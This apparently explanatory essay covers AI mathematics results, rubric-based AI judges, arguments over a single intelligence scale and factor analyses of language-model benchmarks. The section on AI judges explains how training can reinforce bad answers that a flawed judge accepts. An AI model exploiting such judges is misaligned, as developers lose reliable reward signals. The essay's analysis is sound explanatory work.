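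Unsolved problems are a better test of that. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that the company said resolved or made substantial progress on long-standing open problems. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its prices for an existing model. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

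On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unnamed model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science.

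Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper, so a mathematician still has to compare them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that some manuscripts have no Lean version, and that OpenAI says these could contain problems.

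Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI soon made corrections, withdrawing three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revising 14 others. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, but this counts only the flaws found by then. Outside mathematicians had not verified many of the results, and the advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed them. It is too early to say that the model has solved hundreds of open problems, though the Lean proofs make it unlikely that the whole collection is worthless.

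It can also be hard to tell how much of a result came from the model. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint, the model worked for about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying the result took another 17. But Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

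### What is known about how these models learned mathematics

OpenAI has published little about the training behind these results, and GPT-6 Astra's system card leaves the source of the reward unclear. More is known about the models that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, says it trained a version of Gemini with reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. It also gave the model good solutions to earlier problems, general hints and more time to think. OpenAI's team emphasised general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

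These accounts mention checked reasoning, human solutions and extra computation together. OpenAI's commercial models have also learned from people's demonstrations and ratings. So the mathematics results suggest that a system trained partly on human feedback can outperform human experts on some problems, but they don't show that the feedback was the cause. AlphaGo Zero outperformed human experts at Go without any human feedback, which makes training on results a more plausible cause.

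### Rubrics and AI judges

Most requests have no answer key. Developers can still train on them by giving an AI judge a rubric and using the judge's scores as the reward. For a medical question, the rubric might award five points for recommending urgent care, three for asking about other medicines and one for avoiding jargon. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns six of the nine points, or 0.67. Experts write the rubric once, and the judge can then score thousands of answers.

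This brings human judgment back in through the choice of criteria, and it adds the judge's own mistakes. Suppose a judge gives one overall verdict, accepts every good answer and wrongly accepts 5% of bad ones. How useful its approval is depends on how often the model is already right:

| Share of the model's answers that are good | Share of accepted answers that are good |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
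| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |

A judge that looks reliable on easy tasks can therefore mislead on hard ones, where a model has the most to learn. If the judge's mistakes are random, training still moves in the right direction, because a given good answer is more likely to earn a reward than a given bad one. But if the judge always accepts the same kind of bad answer, then in the bottom row that kind starts out about five times as common as good answers. Both earn full marks, so training mostly reinforces the bad ones. An exact check avoids this problem and can pick out one correct solution among 1,000.

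Even in mathematics, checking the final answer covers only part of the work. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI described its attempts at ten research problems that required complete proofs, and said that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Lean helps with proofs because mathematics has exact rules of inference, which medical advice and plans for an electricity supply lack. Some results of following such advice or plans can eventually serve as the "grounded rewards" that Silver and Sutton propose, but the reward from a thirty-year plan would come far too late for training.

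### Whether the skill carries over

A developer might not need a reward for every task if reasoning learned on problems with checkable answers also helped elsewhere. Yue and colleagues found that pass@1 rose from 34.5% to 74.4% in 150 training steps on a different set of mathematics problems from the one used in training. Part of such a gain can come from how the model formats its answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box the model drew, the original model's scores rose on every test, so some of its apparent mistakes had been failures to put the answer in the expected place.

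Skills also don't always transfer between problems that a program can mark. *RL Grokking Recipe* found that models coped well with variations and new combinations of the problems they had trained on, but kept failing on what it calls "transformative" changes. Developers therefore can't assume that skills learned on problems with an answer key will carry over to work without one, such as legal advice.

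The October manuscripts may show the same difficulty within mathematics. In Information Age, a mathematician describes a colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. This is one reader's reaction to one paper, but it fits OpenAI's earlier finding that people became worse at judging a model's solutions when training rewarded only the right answer. A check in Lean passes unreadable proofs as well as clear ones, so training a model only on that check would not reward clear writing.

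## Arguments for and against ranking all minds on one scale

A model that proves theorems its raters can't, but can't explain them clearly, may be ahead of the raters in one ability and behind in another. To decide whether it is smarter overall, you have to combine the two abilities into one measure. Some researchers think a single scale can rank any mind, human or artificial, and two of them have written a formula for it. Others argue that every such scale rests on arbitrary choices, so calling one mind smarter than another means little unless you say what it is smarter at.

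### One score or a list of scores

You can compare minds without a single scale by keeping a list of scores, one for each ability. One mind dominates another if it scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. Here are some invented scores out of 10 for a computer program, an experienced pilot and a trainee:

| | Translation | Navigation | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 9 | 2 | 4 |
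| Pilot | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Trainee | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The pilot dominates the trainee. The program translates better than the pilot but does everything else worse, so neither dominates the other. Dominance doesn't rank the program and the trainee either.

A weighted average puts all three in order, but the order depends on the weights:

| Weights for translation, navigation and conversation | Program | Pilot | Trainee |
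|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Equal | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 3.8 | 6.8 | 4.8 |

The program drops from first place to last as navigation gains weight. The pilot beats the trainee in every row, and would with any positive weights.

An average also assumes that a point is worth the same on every test. If an examiner marked navigation out of 100 instead of 10, it would count ten times as much. Dominance doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on who is ahead on each ability.

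However, dominance becomes rare as more abilities are compared. If two minds are equally likely to be ahead on each ability, independently of the others, the chance that one mind is ahead on all n abilities is 2 × (1/2)^n. That is 25% for three abilities and 0.2% for ten.

### A formula for universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define a single intelligence score for any agent, meaning anything that acts in pursuit of a goal. They define intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They measure success itself rather than abilities such as planning or memory, which they treat as causes of success.

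An environment, in their sense, receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result, and earns a reward if it was right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

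Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. The other terms are:

- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, also called its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

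There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, an intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6 and 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will tend to do well on Legg and Hutter's measure.

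Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov, to show how the formula ranks a specialist. Deep Blue earns a lot of reward in chess, but it can't do anything else, and chess is only one environment with a small weight. It therefore ranks below a very basic program that records which action earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. If the rules of chess had been changed, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but engineers would have had to adapt Deep Blue.

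The formula could in principle give a chimpanzee, a person and a chatbot each a score, but no program can calculate K for every environment, so people can only approximate the score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that it is hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the weights make an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent that excelled only in complicated environments would therefore get hardly any credit. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to justify this formula.

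### Why the ranking depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on its language, which in the formula is set by a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of machine hardly matters. A program can run on a different machine if you add a translator to the start, so switching machines lengthens the shortest description of an environment by at most the length of the translator.

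But a small difference in program length can change an environment's weight greatly. With a 10-bit translator, the weight can fall to 1/1,024 of its original value. An invented example with two environments, a maze and an auction, shows how this can reverse a ranking. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the auction, while agent B's is 0.3 in the maze and 0.8 in the auction. The program lengths are unrealistically short to keep the numbers readable.

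| Reference machine | Maze | Auction | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 bits | 6 bits | 0.116 | 0.050 |
| Second | 6 bits | 3 bits | 0.039 | 0.105 |

Neither agent has changed, but B has overtaken A.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that changing the reference machine can have a far more extreme effect. AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score on a given reference machine, but its score on a different machine can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Any behaviour that a computer can follow, such as always pressing the left button, can score arbitrarily close to the highest on some machines.

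The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to one habit, in this case pressing the left button. The first time the agent does anything else, all rewards stop for good. Leike and Hutter choose the weights so that this environment counts for nearly all of the total. An agent designed for those weights will keep pressing left unless it expects almost no reward from doing so.

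Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" without some natural choice of machine. The machines in their proof are contrived, and you could try to rule them out by allowing only machines that can imitate a standard one with a short program. But you would then have to choose the standard machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes. The proof doesn't establish that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change how a person and a chess computer rank, although nobody can calculate the exact scores to check.

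Leike and Hutter also prove that if you count every environment a computer could simulate, no agent dominates any other, because for each agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does. In an environment that rewards only behaving like a thermostat, a thermostat outperforms a scientist who tries anything else. So no agent can literally be "better at everything", and a claim of dominance is useful only if we specify which tasks count.

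### Measuring how fast a mind learns

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different measure of a system's intelligence, its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how much the new tasks differ from that practice.

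By this definition, a system can have enormous skill without much intelligence. AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games against itself to beat the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. A professional who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. But AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, while a human beginner already knows a great deal about shapes, territory and opponents. To compare the two fairly, you would have to decide how much to adjust for the human's head start.

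Two minds can also rank in one order on skill and the opposite order on learning. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly to new situations but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid. They point out that the answer depends on the time allowed, since someone who solves a problem immediately may only have more experience, and someone with unlimited time could try every possible solution.

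Chollet's definition gives a score only relative to a chosen set of tasks. He calls human intelligence general "in a limited sense", because the usual set contains tasks that matter to people. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes some of his examples of tasks outside that set. People can find fairly short routes through a set of towns, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. They also can't picture shapes in four dimensions. A test of such tasks would rank people very differently from a test of tasks they care about.

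### The strange-intelligence argument

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions rather than a single scale, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel, for instance, can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which few people could do. Kelly concluded that belief in a coming takeover by superhuman AI was closer to religion than to science.

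In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said it is a common fallacy to assume that a chess computer's intelligence is on the same continuum as a person's, so that progress in chess is a step towards human intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the most careful recent version of the case against a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They build on work by fellow philosopher Susan Schneider, who rejects the common picture in which AI advances from narrow skills to human level and then to superintelligence. Schneider describes current chatbots as "savant systems", which far exceed people at some tasks and fall well short at others. They would have to get worse at some tasks to match an ordinary person exactly. She warns that people who expect to see a humanlike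 AI first may be unprepared for superintelligence.

Schneider's point would hold even if there were a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare it to climbing a mountain, where everyone who reaches the top has to pass the three-quarters mark, but not by the same path. They go further and deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments.
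2. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a mind can do well with some and badly with others.
3. Nobody can sort these goals and environments into types and weight them without making arbitrary choices.
4. Different choices, all about equally plausible, can give very different results.
5. Therefore, no single scale of intelligence has a special claim to be the right one.

The first premise is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, so the two sides start from similar ideas of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel support the second by noting that people can't communicate with dolphins by echolocation or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. People also depend on their surroundings. Almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space, just as a language model fails on a server without power.

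For the third premise, they imagine someone who divides all cognitive work into types, weights them and gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. Another model, about as plausible, would give it a very different number. Vision, for example, takes sophisticated processing to work out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room, but it isn't obvious that it belongs in the same measure as verbal puzzles. Leaving it out ignores a large part of what people's minds do, while including it means deciding how much it counts.

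Leike and Hutter's result strengthens this premise. Legg and Hutter's formula was a serious attempt to find weights that didn't depend on human preferences, but it still needs a reference machine, and the choice of machine can change the ranking.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it thinks like us, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. They expect AI to remain strange and to make mistakes that few people would make. For example, changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it. Critics often take this as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to image features that people can't see. They compare the classifier's errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people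 lack intelligence.

So you can infer little about the rest of a system's abilities from one bizarre mistake or one impressive result. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, which were designed for people, but that these scores don't establish human-level ability in general.

### Comparisons that survive without a single scale

The strange-intelligence argument is a strong objection to giving every mind an exact score, but a weaker one to saying that one particular mind is smarter than another. Arbitrary weights are a problem only if changing them changes the answer, which never happens when comparing the pilot and the trainee. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric".

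A 2017 parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, makes the same point about size. It argues that no machine can ever be larger than a person, partly because "human-level largeness" might refer to height, weight or volume. A lorry exceeds a person on all three, so you can call it larger without choosing between them. Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless fails in the same way if a system can surpass humans in every ability that people care about.

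**Correlated abilities.** A single score can also be useful if minds that are good at one thing are usually good at others. Suppose that every pair of abilities has a correlation of r across a group of minds. One researcher scores the minds by averaging k abilities, and another by averaging k different ones. Their two sets of scores then have a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With five abilities each and r = 0.5, the correlation is 0.83, so the researchers would mostly agree about who was smarter even though they chose no abilities in common. With r = 0.1, it drops to 0.36, and the choice of abilities matters a great deal.

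Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a single scale loses a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak", so part of their case depends on measuring those correlations. The correlations among people's abilities, which psychologists summarise as a general factor, might justify a single score for people without justifying one for people and machines together. Similarly, height gives a fair idea of a person's weight because tall people tend to be heavier, but it would be a poor guide to the weight of a ladder.

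**Superiority in virtually all domains.** Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines superintelligence without requiring a single scale. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote it, a superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is close to dominance, but "of interest" rules out worlds that reward thermostats, and "virtually all" allows a few exceptions. Elsewhere in the book, however, Bostrom writes as if AI were moving up a scale with a human baseline on it.

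The definition does require a list of domains. If you count mathematics as one domain, a system that proves theorems but miscounts the words in a paragraph is ahead in that domain. If you count theorem proving and counting separately, it is ahead in one and behind in the other. The definition also leaves to judgment how many exceptions "virtually all" allows. But these choices matter less as the system's lead spreads to more tasks, and they stop mattering if it is ahead on every task in even the most detailed list.

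A mind can be very unlike ours and still beat us at every ability. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that several approaches to machine intelligence allow for radically non-human systems but still compare them with people on dimensions such as reasoning, planning and learning. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, likewise gives human and artificial intelligence their own regions in a space of possible minds. We can't infer where a system will be later from the region it is in now. If the program in the first table improved to 9 for navigation and 8 for conversation, it would dominate the pilot and still have a quite different profile.

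In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess is in the foothills, and movement and social interaction are on the peaks. Computers are like rising water, which had already covered the lowlands and was reaching the foothills. Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century. Until then, computers would be better than humans at some things and worse at others.

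Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ. They may be right, but this is a forecast about technology and doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale. A calculator works differently from a person doing sums on paper, yet it is better at every sum.

A system may also not need dominance to have power over people. Yampolskiy points out that humans don't dominate other animals, since dogs can smell things we can't and no human can learn to speak an animal's "language". Yet human decisions determine what happens to many other species. He thinks an AI system could be dangerous even if it were superior in only a few strategic domains. If so, Kelly could be right about the dimensions and his argument would still offer little reassurance about AI.

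The forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* argues that no one-dimensional graph could sensibly include both a person and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model could write computer code and speak dozens of languages, but when asked for a text of exactly 269 words, it wrote 401. One commenter replied that a newer model managed the 269 words, and that such silly mistakes tend not to last. Another agreed that a single number describes current models badly, but expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. If so, a graph could show the overall trend without being very misleading, even if it left out the period when AI was better at some tasks and worse at others.

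This defence of the graph depends on the forecast. If AI keeps improving at what it already does well and stays weak elsewhere, the uneven middle will last, and the graph won't show what matters most to someone deciding which tasks to give AI.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

The scale from narrow AI to general intelligence and beyond usually treats people as the example of generality. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, rejected that premise on The Information Bottleneck podcast (*EP20*, 15 December 2025). According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". His main example was chess. He said "we suck" at it because people can't remember and explore enough possible moves.

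Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and that such a system could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He found it more telling that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

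LeCun had argued for years that human intelligence is specialized. In a 2019 interview that Yampolskiy quotes, he imagined cutting the million or so nerve fibres that run from an eye to the brain and reconnecting them in a random order. All the information would still arrive, but he argued that even an infant's brain would never learn to see as well as yours does, because the visual system relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. A learner that didn't rely on this arrangement would find the scrambled image no harder than the original. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, quoted in *AMI not AGI?*, he called "artificial general intelligence" a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized".

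LeCun and his co-authors answered Hassabis in the 2026 paper by Goldfeder and colleagues. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Counting the possible tasks supports this claim. If a task is to answer yes or no to each pattern of n on-off signals, there are 2^(2^n) such tasks. That is 256 for three signals and about 18 billion billion for six, and an optic nerve carries about a million signals.

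Nearly all of those tasks are useless, though. Most have arbitrary answers with no pattern to learn. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, which both sides mention, all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. By that measure, Magnus Carlsen, the best chess computer and a random guesser are equal. Chollet, as Yampolskiy quotes him, objects that the problems in our universe are nothing like an equal mixture of all possible ones. LeCun's argument therefore shows that people aren't universal, but Hassabis had not claimed they were.

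But Hassabis's definition is too broad. A cheap laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, so being a Turing machine "in theory" doesn't explain why people seem so much more capable than laptops. What people can learn in a lifetime is more relevant, and by that standard their abilities are broad but have clear gaps.

The word "general" can also have a weaker meaning. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports on a proposal to judge AI as we judge people, through increasingly demanding evidence. On this view, a general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, master every task or work like a human brain. This avoids the dispute about universality, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and of what kind.

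Hassabis and LeCun disagreed less in practice than their public exchange suggested. Fortune (2026) reported that both men doubted language models alone would reach human-level general intelligence, and that Hassabis said in January 2026 that current AI systems were "nowhere near" it. The Decoder later reported LeCun's view that real intelligence means solving new problems without prior training, a test similar in spirit to Chollet's. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace general intelligence as its goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at anything important they do and also to do things they can't.

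That goal still requires comparing people with machines, which LeCun also does. According to Yampolskiy, LeCun said in 2020 that it made sense to speak of rat-level, cat-level, dog-level and human-level intelligence, but not of general intelligence. A rat can follow scents that no person can detect, so those levels already involve a judgment about which abilities matter most.

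## What test scores show about the number of dimensions

Test results can show how strongly different abilities correlate. Psychologists have studied this in people for more than a century. Since 2023, researchers have applied the same methods to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of tasks for AI systems) as a test.

### How factor analysis works

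Suppose a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.6. If we rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, the total variance is 3. We want to know how much of that variance a single number per person can account for.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise you could raise the variance just by using bigger weights. The three tests are interchangeable here, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3. The variance of the sum is

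(1/3) × (3 + 6 × 0.6) = 2.2

where the 3 comes from the tests' own variances and the 6 × 0.6 from the three pairs, each of which counts twice. This is the first component's eigenvalue, and 2.2 out of 3 is 73%. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.4, or 13% of the variance each. If the tests had been unrelated, each component would have carried a third.

Factor analysis has a slightly different aim. It divides each score into a part that the tests share and a part that belongs to one test alone, including luck on the day:

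score on test i = λᵢ × F + eᵢ

F is the person's level on the common factor, and eᵢ is everything specific to the test. The loading λᵢ (lambda) measures how strongly scores on the test rise with the factor. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Each loading is therefore √0.6, or about 0.77. The factor accounts for 60% of the total variance and all the variance that the tests share. The same data can give 73%, 60% or 100%, depending on the method and on whether the researcher divides by total or shared variance.

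The second component is larger when tests form clusters. If two verbal tests and two spatial tests have a correlation of 0.8 within each pair and 0.4 between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 2.6, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2. The first component adds up all four scores and accounts for 65% of the variance. The second accounts for 25% and subtracts the spatial scores from the verbal ones, so it separates people who are better with words from people who are better with shapes.

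Researchers need a rule for deciding whether a component like that counts as a dimension. A common one is parallel analysis, in which they generate random scores for the same number of people and tests and keep only the components that are larger than random data usually produce. This rule can miss a real cluster. The second component in this example would usually fall just short, because random data tend to give a value slightly above 1.

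### General and separate abilities in people

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a general factor, g, contributes to performance on every test. Later research has confirmed the correlations many times. Ilić and Gignac (2024) summarise this research in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*: two cognitive tests typically have a correlation of 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in people's scores. Researchers have found a general factor in many human cultures and in orangutans, dogs and deer.

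That leaves at least half the variance for other things. In 1938, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone argued for about seven separate "primary mental abilities", including word fluency, memory and spatial visualisation. The dispute was partly about how to describe the same numbers. You can describe the four-test example equally well by a general component and a contrast between verbal and spatial scores, or by a verbal factor and a spatial factor. But the verbal and spatial factors correlate with each other, as did Thurstone's primary abilities, so analysing those correlations gives a general factor again.

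The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model, which many psychologists now use, combines the two views in a hierarchy. It places g at the top, about 16 broad abilities below it, and narrower skills below those. The broad abilities include short-term memory, visual processing and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). On this view, a person has both an overall level and a profile of strengths.

Howard Gardner's 1983 theory of multiple intelligences holds that people have several largely independent intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones. Visser, Ashton and Vernon (2006) tested this by giving 200 adults two tests for each of eight proposed intelligences. The tests of language, logic, spatial ability, knowledge of nature and understanding other people all loaded substantially on one general factor. The musical, bodily and self-knowledge tests had lower loadings. Gardner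 objected that many of the tests relied on language and logic whatever they were supposed to measure. Even so, the result is strong evidence that the more academic abilities are not independent, but much weaker evidence against the independence of musical and bodily abilities.

### What a general factor does not explain

Spearman thought of g as something like mental energy that every task draws on. Such an energy would explain why the three tests correlate at 0.6, but so would other mechanisms that don't involve it.

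Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman's, suggested that each test draws on many small mental skills. Suppose people vary independently on 100 of these skills, and each test score is the sum of a random 60 of them. Any two tests then share 36 skills on average, which gives a correlation of 0.6 (36/60), even though none of the 100 skills is more general than the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) derived a general factor from abilities that help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary, for example, might learn more from arithmetic lessons. In their model, each ability i has its own limit Kᵢ, and the limits are unrelated to one another. When growth stops, the ability has reached

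xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

where the sum runs over the other abilities and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Say there are three abilities, their limits vary equally from child to child, and every M is 0.24. Raising one child's limit for vocabulary by 10 points eventually raises her vocabulary by 11.8 points and each of her other abilities by 3.7. Across many children, the final abilities have a correlation of about 0.6, although there was nothing general about them at the start.

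A single round of testing can't distinguish these mechanisms, because they all produce the same table of correlations. But training would have different effects under each one. If people could strengthen one common capacity, everything that depends on it would improve. In van der Maas's model, practising one ability helps the others a little. In Thomson's model, practising one task helps with another only if both use some of the same small skills.

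### How many factors researchers find in language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, predicting text and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). A single dimension can't easily describe a change like that. InstructGPT similarly did worse on some public tests after its training. But the researchers had only slightly more models than tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

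Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, well above the human figure. They found a strong general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading, though they had expected four broad abilities like those in the CHC model. They suggest that the general factor is stronger than in people partly because most of the benchmarks have so many questions that luck hardly matters, and because models don't get tired. The tests were also fairly alike, and none measured spatial ability, so they declined to call the factor general intelligence.

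A general factor shows which scores rise together, not how high they are. It could be just as strong in a group of models that were all far below human level.

Most later studies also found one dominant factor. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) found it in Danish, although one small model specialised in Danish did well at writing and failed at knowledge and comprehension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found it in recent models on widely used benchmarks. So did *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which examined whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to measure.

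| Study | Test-takers | Tests | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | General factor: 66% |
| Holm and colleagues | 83 models | 8, in Danish | First component: 75% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 | One factor: 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | First component: 79% |

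A configuration in Zhu's study is one model at one effort setting, so the same model can appear more than once.

The number of factors found depends on the rule for keeping them and on the choice of tests. Zhu mentions a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues that used more lenient rules and found eight factors in 60 models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to incomplete sets of tests. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI systems may need different tests.

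Less familiar tests show signs of further dimensions. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models on six kinds of creative work. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance, and it remained after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, so models that reason equally well can still differ in creativity across several kinds of work. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models pictures with a missing piece to fill in, and the scores barely correlated (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. That figure comes from ten models at most, but it suggests that the dominant factor is strong partly because standard benchmarks test similar things.

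A minor dimension can also be useful even if a statistical rule rejects it. Parallel analysis kept only one factor in Zhu's data, because the second eigenvalue was 0.91 and random data of the same size gave values up to about 1.57. Zhu held out each of four benchmarks based on paid work or multi-step tool use, and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. A simple average predicted 77% of the variation between models, and three factors predicted 81%. The gain was small but unlikely to be due to chance. It disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, though these were less accurate overall.

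### Newer and larger models do better at most things

If you test children aged 4 to 14, nearly all the scores will correlate, because older children do better at almost everything. Samples of language models have a similar problem. They mix models of different ages and sizes, and the newer and larger ones tend to do better on most benchmarks.

A trend over time can create a strong factor by itself. Suppose that among the models released in any one year, mathematics and translation scores are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. Over three years, the average on both tests rises from 50 to 60 to 70. A researcher who pools equal numbers of models from each year will find a correlation of 0.73 between the two tests, the same as Ilić and Gignac's average.

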